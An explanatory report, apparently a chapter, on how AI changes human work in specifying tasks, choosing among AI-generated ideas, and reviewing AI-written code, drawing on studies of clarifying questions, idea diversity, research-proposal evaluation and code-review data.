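Questions closed about 62 percent of the gap between Luna's worst and best scores. Luna failed a quarter of the jobs even with the complete requirements, so incomplete requirements were not the only problem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the jobs after asking its own questions. It also did much better than Luna on a separate test of whether it had understood the client, which suggests that agents are getting better at helping people specify what they want.

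The client in the experiment was another AI model that had the complete requirements, and a separate model checked its replies. Real clients are busy, and some don't know the answers to an agent's questions. The experiment measured how well agents recover information the client already has. It didn't let clients form new preferences by looking at a draft.

Questions also take time that AI is supposed to save. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that too many can waste people's effort without improving the result. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes a way to pick out questions whose answers would change what the program does. By that standard, the agent doesn't need to ask which city the manager has in mind if it would give the same advice about a warehouse in Łódź or in Poznań.

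According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops work, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent). Picking from a list still specifies what is wanted, but it usually takes less time than writing instructions from scratch.

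### Is the burden falling?

Engineers at Anthropic can now give Claude a goal without specifying the method. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like.

In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

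A Claude model decided which sessions were successes. It counted a session if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. This leaves out several things:

- The judge may not know about a requirement that the user never mentioned.
- People who check less also make fewer corrections, which can make the agent look more successful.
- The measure doesn't show whether the result was still useful a month later, or whether the task was worth doing.

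The judge might also share the agent's blind spots, and the mix of tasks changes over time. But these problems would have to have grown a great deal in six months to explain a 50-point rise, so the improvement is more believable than the exact level of 76 percent. It is also stronger evidence for some goals than others. Everyone can see that the engineer's goal has been met once the jobs stop crashing, but there is no such signal for the decision about Poland.

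Measured success rates depend heavily on how researchers define success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Of the sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task, 77 percent were at least partly successful, but only 15 percent were full successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. For users at an intermediate level or above, the figures were 91 to 92 percent and 28 to 33 percent.

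In these sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Knowing the subject seems to let people give less instruction for each piece of work. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software workers'.

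The comparison between experts and novices is partly circular, because Claude rated people's expertise from the same sessions. One sign it looked for was how precisely they framed their directions. The finding is therefore close to the claim that precise requests work better. A session that goes smoothly for other reasons may also make the user look more expert.

### Who chooses the goal

Many people who expect AI to decide how work is done still think humans will choose the goals. They argue that goals depend on private experience. One of the espresso company's owners may remember nearly losing the business in an earlier expansion, and an AI can't look up how much that still weighs on her. They also argue that a goal requires someone's will. Even if an AI perfectly predicted what the owners would choose, they would still not have made the choice.

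The argument from experience is the weaker of the two, because people reveal their experience in what they say and do. An agent that has read ten years of the owner's emails might guess her wishes better than a newly hired manager could. The argument from will is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what the AI knows.

But people can exercise their will without making many decisions. The owners could tell an agent to earn more abroad without endangering the business at home, and let it pick the country. The choice of country, which was a goal when they chose Poland themselves, would then be part of the method.

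Broad goals work less well if the owners object to some results only when they see them, such as a plan that would close a factory in their home town. Delegating the choice of projects also requires an agent that is good at finding worthwhile ones, an ability close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment when it chooses goals. For now, people who set only broad goals save time but probably get worse projects.

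### Writing the specification first

Some programmers try to settle these questions before an agent writes any code. In specification-first development, people and agents write a document that describes what the software should do, and the agent works from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

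The method might reduce later checking, because a specification can be much shorter than the program. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should review the specification instead of every line of code, since an agent can always generate the code again, but also points out that an error in the specification spreads to every version. A correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct program either, as Luna's failures with complete requirements show, so a person or an automatic test still has to check the code.

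Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, goes further and argues that how carefully people specify AI-assisted software, not the model's ability, limits how dependable it can be. Farrag's evidence is a review of 67 sources and a small pilot with three teams. Li and colleagues' experiment supports part of this, since complete requirements raised Luna's success rate from 6 to 75 percent. But Astra did much better than Luna given the same incomplete requests, so the model's ability matters too.

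Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active projects. Practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable but that planning and reviewing took more work. They used specifications mostly for new features. Many specifications included details of how the code should work, which may help the agent but go out of date when the code changes. The interviews didn't measure hours, so it is unclear whether the time saved later exceeds the extra time spent at the start. Specifications also need checking. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), an AI reviewer's first pass reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 planning documents, though the study had no control group.

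More detail doesn't always help the agent. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19 percent as they added requirements to a prompt. The requests in OpenAI's GDPval test were complete, but Patwardhan and colleagues report that when the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they tested in 2025 lost to human experts, the most common reason was that they didn't fully follow instructions.

Whether a detailed specification saves time depends largely on how often people reuse it. Suppose the manager spends three extra hours writing one for market analyses, and it saves her an hour of checking on each memo. She loses two hours on the first memo, breaks even on the third and has saved 37 hours by the fortieth. If each memo covers a new country and she has to spend half an hour updating the specification for it, she breaks even on the sixth memo and has saved only 17 hours by the fortieth.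 If each update takes an hour, the time she saves on checking never makes up for the three hours she spent writing the specification.

Preventing a wrong draft saves time too, but less than it used to. When an analyst needed a week to redo the memo, it was worth spending three hours on careful instructions. An agent can redo it in minutes, so a bad draft mainly wastes the time the manager spends reading it. For a one-off memo, she may do better to write a short request and revise it after seeing the draft. That approach is much riskier if the agent will sign a lease or email customers before she looks.

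Specifications reduce checking most when software can test whether the work meets them. If a manager asks for a link beside every figure, a program can find any figure without one. If she asks for a memo that takes the company's reputation seriously, an AI agent may write a better memo, but she still has to read it to find out whether it did.

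## Brainstorming with AI and choosing among ideas

Before anyone can specify a project, someone has to think of it and choose it over the alternatives. The espresso company's owners chose Poland, but they could have rented out machines, sold spare parts online or repaired other makers' equipment. An AI can list a hundred such ideas in a minute, which gives the owners some of what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment, but they still have to decide which one to pursue.

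### Drawing ideas and picking one

Suppose that the values of ideas for a new line of business follow a bell curve with an average of 100,000 euros and a standard deviation of 50,000 euros. Nobody knows what an idea is worth when it first comes up, so each new one is like a random draw. On average, the best of 10 ideas is worth 177,000 euros and the best of 100 is worth 225,000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before.

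The owners get these amounts only if they can recognise the best idea. Suppose they rate every idea and back the highest-rated one. They get half of the gain over an average idea if their ratings correlate 0.5 with the true values, and 30 percent of it if the correlation is 0.3.

| Number of ideas | Value of the best idea | Value of the top-rated idea, correlation 0.5 | Value of the top-rated idea, correlation 0.3 |
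|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 177,000 | 138,000 | 123,000 |
| 100 | 225,000 | 163,000 | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | 262,000 | 181,000 | 149,000 |
| 10,000 | 293,000 | 196,000 | 158,000 |

Owners whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' actual quality do as well choosing from 10 ideas as owners with a correlation of 0.3 do choosing from 100. With 100 ideas, they do better than owners with a correlation of 0.3 do with 10,000.

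The table assumes that people judge a long list as accurately as a short one. Suppose instead that the manager has only ten hours to rate ideas, and her ratings get noisier the less time she spends on each. If six minutes per idea gives a correlation of 0.71, and halving the time doubles the variance of her errors, she does best with about 50 ideas, earning 192,000 euros. With 1,000 ideas, she has 36 seconds for each and earns 149,000, less than the 173,000 she would earn with ten. She would do better to rate 50 of the thousand and ignore the rest. She could probably do better still by skimming them all and spending most of her time on the promising ones.

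There is some support for treating ideas as random draws. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* cites research on human brainstorming in which ideas 2,901 to 3,000 were as good as the first hundred. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that the quality of the best idea depends not only on the number of ideas but also on how good they are on average and how much they vary. Variation helps because people can discard the bad ideas.

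### How good are AI's ideas?

Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas for products that could sell to college students for 50 dollars or less. They took 200 at random from a contest among MBA students in 2021, before chatbots were common, and had GPT-4 produce another 200 in 2023. For half of GPT-4's ideas, the prompt included six good ideas from earlier contests. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 people rating each idea.

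The average purchase probability was 40.4 percent for the students' ideas, 46.4 percent for GPT-4's, and 49.3 percent for those GPT-4 produced after seeing examples. GPT-4's average lead was modest, but it produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas because few of the students' ideas were rated far enough above the student average to compete.

Better writing explains little of GPT-4's advantage over the students. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed both versions to new raters. The rewriting raised the average purchase probability by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 2.3 points.

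The same check shows that the ratings were noisy. An idea's score in the original wording correlated only 0.53 with its score in the new wording. If the wording made no real difference, nearly half of the variation in scores was noise, and an idea that scored ten points above average would probably score only about five points above it with a second set of raters. This doesn't undermine the comparison between students and GPT-4, because the noise affected both. But a company that picked the top-rated idea should expect it to be somewhat worse than its score suggests, and people who say they would buy a product may not actually buy it.

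### When everyone gets the same idea

AI can improve each person's idea while making a group's ideas less varied. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people came up with one idea each, with or without ChatGPT. In one, they had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, and 94 percent of the ChatGPT group's ideas overlapped with others. Penn Today reports that the ideas people had without AI were all unique. People who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts, according to Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025).

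These participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the toy task was an extreme case, but the ChatGPT groups had narrower sets of ideas in all five experiments. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found the same trade-off in creative writing, where AI made individual pieces more creative but the collection more alike. This loss of variety is a much bigger problem for a company that asks a hundred employees for suggestions and gets many versions of the same idea than for a parent inventing one toy.

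Repetition also limits what a company can gain by asking one AI for more ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, although the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Software removed the duplicates, so nobody had to read them. For the espresso company, the best of 4,000 distinct ideas would be worth 281,000 euros, compared with 237,000 for the best of 200.

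Something similar may be happening in science as a whole. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes an analysis of 41 million papers. The analysis found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5 percent. But AI tools work best on topics with plenty of data, so scientists may have moved toward those topics without AI suggesting what to study.

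A less varied set of ideas can still include the good ones. In the contest for student products, the more a student's idea differed from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy the product. Students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. For cheap consumer products, then, GPT-4 mostly missed ideas that few people wanted. Averaging the scores of 20 raters could still undervalue an odd product that a small group would love.

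### Getting variety back

Companies can recover most of the lost variety with better prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several methods and scored each set of 100 ideas for diversity. Their software turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, so a higher score means more variety.

| Where the ideas came from | Diversity |
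|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to revise short drafts to make them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, with no special instructions | 0.679 |
| Original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
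| GPT-4o, with a new session for each idea | 0.452 |

A persona might be a nursing student who works night shifts, and a constraint might be that the product has to fold flat into an envelope. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding scents to the products. Starting a new session for each idea did worst, presumably because each session began with the idea the model was most likely to produce.

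Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, explain these results by separating two problems. The first is that every new session with a model draws on the same pool of knowledge, whereas people start from different places because each of them knows different things. The second is that both people and models tend to stay close to their first ideas. Giving the model a persona helps with the first. Having it draft short titles and revise them to be more different, before writing the ideas out in full, helps with the second.

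Deng and colleagues tested this by asking for fitness products, ten from each person or session. The usual diversity scores partly reflect wording. Two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71. So the researchers had a model sort each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, and they measured diversity by counting the combinations.

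In groups of 83, people's ideas covered 196 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 85. When GPT-4o was given a persona in each session and revised its drafts, its ideas covered 240, 22 percent more than people's did. Asking people to revise their drafts the same way didn't help. Ordinary people picked at random worked best as personas. Famous fitness entrepreneurs gave less variety, perhaps because models associate them with one another.

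The methods ranked in the same order with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But first ideas from separate sessions were less varied with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-4o. Ten sessions with GPT-5.6 covered only about 4 of the 28 categories, compared with about 9 for ten sessions with GPT-4o and about 14 for ten people. Terwiesch and colleagues had found that most later models were more varied than the original GPT-4, but their newest model dated from February 2025, and they asked for ideas in batches of 100, so each model had access to the ideas it had already listed. A thousand people who each ask a current model for one idea may well get less variety than they would have two years ago, even though a single user who knows how to prompt it can get more variety than a group of people would produce.

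Deng and colleagues didn't rate how good the ideas were. More variety gives a company more distinct options, which software can't remove as duplicates, so somebody has to read them.

### What experts can tell from a proposal

Experts find it hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues asked 49 language technology researchers to write one proposal each, then compared these with proposals by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model rewrote all the human proposals in a standard style. Then 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from, spending about half an hour on each.

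The reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel than people's (5.6 versus 4.8 out of 10), but not significantly better overall. People may not have submitted their best work, since on average they placed their proposals at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. In another condition, one of the researchers, instead of the agent, picked the best of the AI's ideas. This raised the average overall score from 4.9 to 5.3, and only 17 of the 49 picks matched the agent's. One person's picks are weak evidence, but they suggest that a better selector can find better ideas in the same set.

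The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers split them into two groups and had each group separate the best quarter of ideas from the worst, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large conferences agreed 66 and 72 percent of the time. Overall scores for the ideas correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found them (0.85) but hardly at all with how feasible reviewers thought they were (0.10).

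In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher got a random idea from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. New reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
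|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects this could be chance, and people spent more time carrying out the human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI's. The evidence that scores fell further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones is much stronger.

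Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Once they saw results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. One included a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which excited a reviewer, but the researcher who carried it out had to use an AI judge instead. Leaving out the six ideas with this problem didn't change the result.

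Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all of the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of AI's research ideas today. The findings about the experts are more likely to remain true. An idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and reviewers tended to find the most exciting AI ideas less exciting once they saw the results. These experts are therefore closer to the right-hand column of the espresso company's table, where going from 10 ideas to 10,000 adds only 35,000 euros.

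### Which suggestions people take up

People also have to want to use a good suggestion. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 AI models had generated from the questions in the scientists' own recent papers. Each scientist saw five hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists replied.

The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered the similar hypotheses less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Likelihood counted more than twice as much as novelty in their willingness to adopt a hypothesis. Senior scientists adopted fewer of the AI's ideas, although they didn't rate them any worse.

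This could be bias or sound judgment. These scientists had just written a paper on the subject. If their evidence supported their hypothesis, a similar one was more likely to be true, and they already had the skills to test it. Either way, a longer and more varied list adds little if people choose the ideas closest to what they already had in mind.

A trial in Kenya is the best evidence on what happens when people act on AI's suggestions in their own businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months after giving some of them, chosen at random, access to a business adviser running on GPT-4.

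The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

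The stronger entrepreneurs may have been better judges of advice. That would fit the model, in which the same list is worth more to someone who chooses well. But in the model's simple version, a bad selector gains little from a list and still does no worse than with an average idea. For poor judgment to explain the weaker entrepreneurs' losses, they must have picked advice that was worse than what they would otherwise have done, perhaps because it sounded authoritative. They may also have had less money to carry out the advice properly, or businesses that it suited less well. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers randomised who got the adviser but not who was a strong entrepreneur.

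### Longer lists and better choices

UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* describes an OpenAI study of messages from 1,819 scientists, more than two-thirds of whom used ChatGPT to generate and refine ideas. They had all applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. In a separate survey, 251 scientists estimated that coming up with ideas would take twice as long without AI. About 45 percent of them said they had to spend time checking or correcting AI's answers.

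Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Validation takes laboratory time as well as judgment, so a backlog of untested ideas wouldn't by itself show that judgment was the bottleneck. Ideas could also pile up because writing down a hypothesis takes almost no effort, even if nobody will ever test it.

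When ideas are easy to test, people don't need to predict as accurately which ones will succeed. Suppose the espresso company's owners have 100 ideas, and their ratings correlate 0.3 with the ideas' true values. The top-rated idea is worth 138,000 euros on average. If the owners instead try the ten top-rated ideas and keep the best, it is worth about 200,000 euros on average, before subtracting the cost of the trials. An agent could set up web pages for ten possible services in an afternoon and count how many cafés ask for a quote. But it can't open ten warehouses, and the owners would have to wait two years to compare them, so they still depend on their ratings for a decision like the one about Poland.

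An AI can also help people choose by raising objections, but it may not include any when it lists ideas. Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested was less likely than scientists to propose that something has no effect. The manager may therefore have to ask the AI what would make an idea fail. An objection she can check quickly, such as that a law forbids the service, saves her time. If she has 100 ideas and would spend six minutes judging each, a one-minute check that eliminates half of them takes 100 minutes in total and saves 300. A vague objection, such as that customers may be slow to change their habits, gives her one more thing to judge.

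None of these experiments measured whether brainstorming with AI made people better at recognising a good idea. The contest for student products suggests that AI can supply better ideas to choose from, but the research proposals suggest that even experts have trouble telling which ideas will work. AI brainstorming therefore gives people more to judge, though the extra ideas can be worth the time. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 earns the espresso company another 11,000 euros, while reading the extra 900 at two minutes each takes 30 hours, or about 1,350 euros of a manager's time. If the ideas differed in value by a tenth as much, as they might for a new brochure, the extra 900 would earn 1,100 euros, less than the cost of reading them.

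## What happens to review when output multiplies

Software companies, open-source projects and scientific conferences keep records of who checked what, which can show what people do when AI gives them more work than they can check. They can let the work wait, check each piece less thoroughly, or have machines check it. If everything waits for a careful human check, how fast people can check limits output. If people check less thoroughly or have machines do it, output can keep growing, but its quality may suffer.

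### The share that gets checked

Gan gives a formula for the share of outputs that get checked:

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κ* × *G*)

Here *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *V* is the time people have for checking, *κ* is the time a person needs to check one output, and *G* is the number of outputs. If people have more time than they need, the share of outputs checked is 1.

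Suppose agents write 100 memos a month for the espresso company. Each takes three hours to check, and the managers have 150 hours, enough for half of them. If software checks a fifth of the memos, 60 percent get checked in total, as in Gan's earlier example. That share falls to 40 percent if the agents write 200 memos, and to 24 percent if they write 1,000. The managers check 40 memos in each case, and software does the rest of the checking.

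To get back to 60 percent with 200 memos, the company could double the managers' hours, halve the time they spend on each memo, or have software do 47 percent of the checking. The formula counts a quick skim as a check, so halving the time appears to have no downside. The formula also treats all memos alike. If the managers can tell which ones are risky, checking 40 percent may cover most of the serious errors.

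### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company during such a surge. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting the change, normally after a colleague has reviewed it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

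The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. Little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He et al. estimate that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

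The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Reviewers also had larger changes to read, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became thinner. People commented on about 39 percent of pull requests before the surge and 21 percent after it. Most of their other reviews were approvals with no comment.

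Because the total grew so much, these percentages understate how much code people stopped reviewing. For every 100 pull requests before the surge there were about 310 after it, which gives roughly these numbers:

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. If commented reviews had grown at the same rate as the number of reviewers, their share would have fallen from 39 to 19 percent (39 × 1.5/3.1), close to the actual 21 percent.

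Even with AI help, reviewers gave detailed feedback on hardly any more changes than before, which supports the claim that human judgment improves slowly (a). But a comment is only a rough sign of careful reading. The company had also set a target for merging code but none for reviewing it, so reviewers might have managed more if asked.

The study is also evidence against a strict limit on the amount of output (b). Merged pull requests nearly tripled with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It is harder to tell whether useful output grew as much.

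#### Where the queue went

At first, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from authors redoing the work. But the changes the company labels as AI-written may be more complicated, which would make them take longer anyway.

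In 2025, the time taken by the slowest tenth of all pull requests, from the first saved change to the end of the process, rose to at least 66 hours. That figure later fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review. Near the end of the period, it also began letting AI systems approve some changes. Reviewers still hadn't caught up. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

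### What a stable reversal rate can tell us

When a change causes trouble, developers can reverse it with another pull request. The share of pull requests that were reversals stayed stable and even fell slightly as AI took over more of the reviewing.

One reading is that AI reviewers replaced people safely. If many more broken changes were getting through, developers would be expected to reverse a larger share of changes. The human reviews that disappeared may not have been worth much either, since people were already approving half of all pull requests without a comment. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same codebase within one or two weeks of a change. Developers opened more fixes after AI-written changes, but also more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

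But reversals mostly reveal problems that someone notices soon. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes break something immediately and get reversed, and careful reviewers used to catch another 20 that would have caused trouble a year later. If the reviewers stop reading and those 20 get through, the reversal rate stays at about 1 percent for the first year.

Developers may also repair faulty code instead of reverting it, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to identify and could account for part of the increase.

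The stable reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain or has security holes. Although the rate was stable, the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times.

Few organisations know how many errors their reviewers miss. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. An organisation could find out more by having experienced people carefully read a random sample of changes that only AI had reviewed, and counting the serious defects they find. For comparison, it could do the same with changes that people had reviewed before merging.

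### Do people review AI's code less?

At first sight, open-source projects seem to give AI-written code very little human attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular GitHub projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16 percent.

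Within the same projects, however, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of AI-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of human-written ones. Much of the headline figure therefore seems to reflect which projects agents work on. The study also does not count silent approvals as review. By that measure, people at the company that doubled its output would have reviewed only 39 percent of pull requests before the surge, instead of 89 percent.

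People reviewed AI-written and human-written pull requests differently. About 26 percent of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix something or run a test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Among pull requests that were reviewed, people were the only reviewers for 8 percent of the AI-written ones and 25 percent of the human-written ones.

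In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which kept people who submitted a great many pull requests from dominating the average.

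Suppose nine people each submit 10 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 80 percent of them. A tenth person submits 90, and colleagues review 60 percent. The review rate across all 180 changes is 70 percent, but the average of the ten people's individual rates is 78 percent. The overall rate is lower because the tenth person submitted half of the changes and had a smaller share of them reviewed.

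The accounts that submitted the most code got the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, typically with automation tools. The review rate for these accounts fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Among projects active throughout the study, the rate fell less, to about 40 percent.

By the second quarter of 2026, human reviewers were also writing 64 percent fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had written on changes in early 2024. The rate fell 54 percent for changes with no sign of AI, though some of these probably did involve AI, because many developers leave no trace of using it.

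People may have spent just as much time reviewing even though they left fewer comments per line. The typical regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. With 46 percent as many comments per line, that comes to about 1.3 times as many comments in total. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests reviewers were spreading a similar amount of feedback over much more code. Some of that code may be padding that needs no comment.

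### How reviewers are adapting

For *Level Up!*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters, such as whether a change was sensibly designed and solved the right problem, while 14 percent disagreed. The shift could be a good use of scarce attention if AI catches the smaller mistakes, but it could also mean that reviewers no longer have time to look for them.

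The survey supports both explanations. Fifty-six percent of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI began helping people write code, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said they more often gave reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, and 19 percent said they did so less often. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

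AI helps with reviewing, but apparently not enough for reviewers to keep up. Most respondents used it, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think that heavy workloads may lead people to use AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI made keeping up harder. The reported gains in speed are uncertain, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

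Respondents were helped most by having time and support from their organisation for reviewing, and by authors and tools doing more of the checking before a reviewer saw the code. For instance, authors could have an AI system review their work and correct the problems before submitting it. In Gan's formula, this reduces *κ*, the time a person needs for each output. The author spends that time instead, but may need less of it than a reviewer who has to work out what the change is for.

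*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and found that they were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with a clear reason and evidence that it worked, and had a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. Respondents were describing what they would do, and a reviewer with forty changes waiting may be less patient.

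Another proposal is to check whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors pick some projects at AI companies and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without AI help. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits could reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they would miss most individual errors. No company has tried them.

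### Four reviews for every paper

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, has faced a similar surge. It reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, according to Gan's analysis of its public records. Reviews rose 16-fold, from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has had about four reviews since 2021, up from three in 2019.

ICLR achieved this partly by requiring, since 2025, that every submission have an author who is registered to review. Reviewing capacity, *V* in the formula, therefore rises with the number of papers, and a surge in submissions no longer has to reduce the share that gets checked. A company could copy the rule by requiring anyone who submits a change to review someone else's. That would keep the number of reviews up, but it couldn't ensure that the new reviewers are as good as the old ones.

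| | 2019 | Peak or turning point | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 (2021) | 3.9 |
| Average words per review | 404 | 507 (2022) | 439 |
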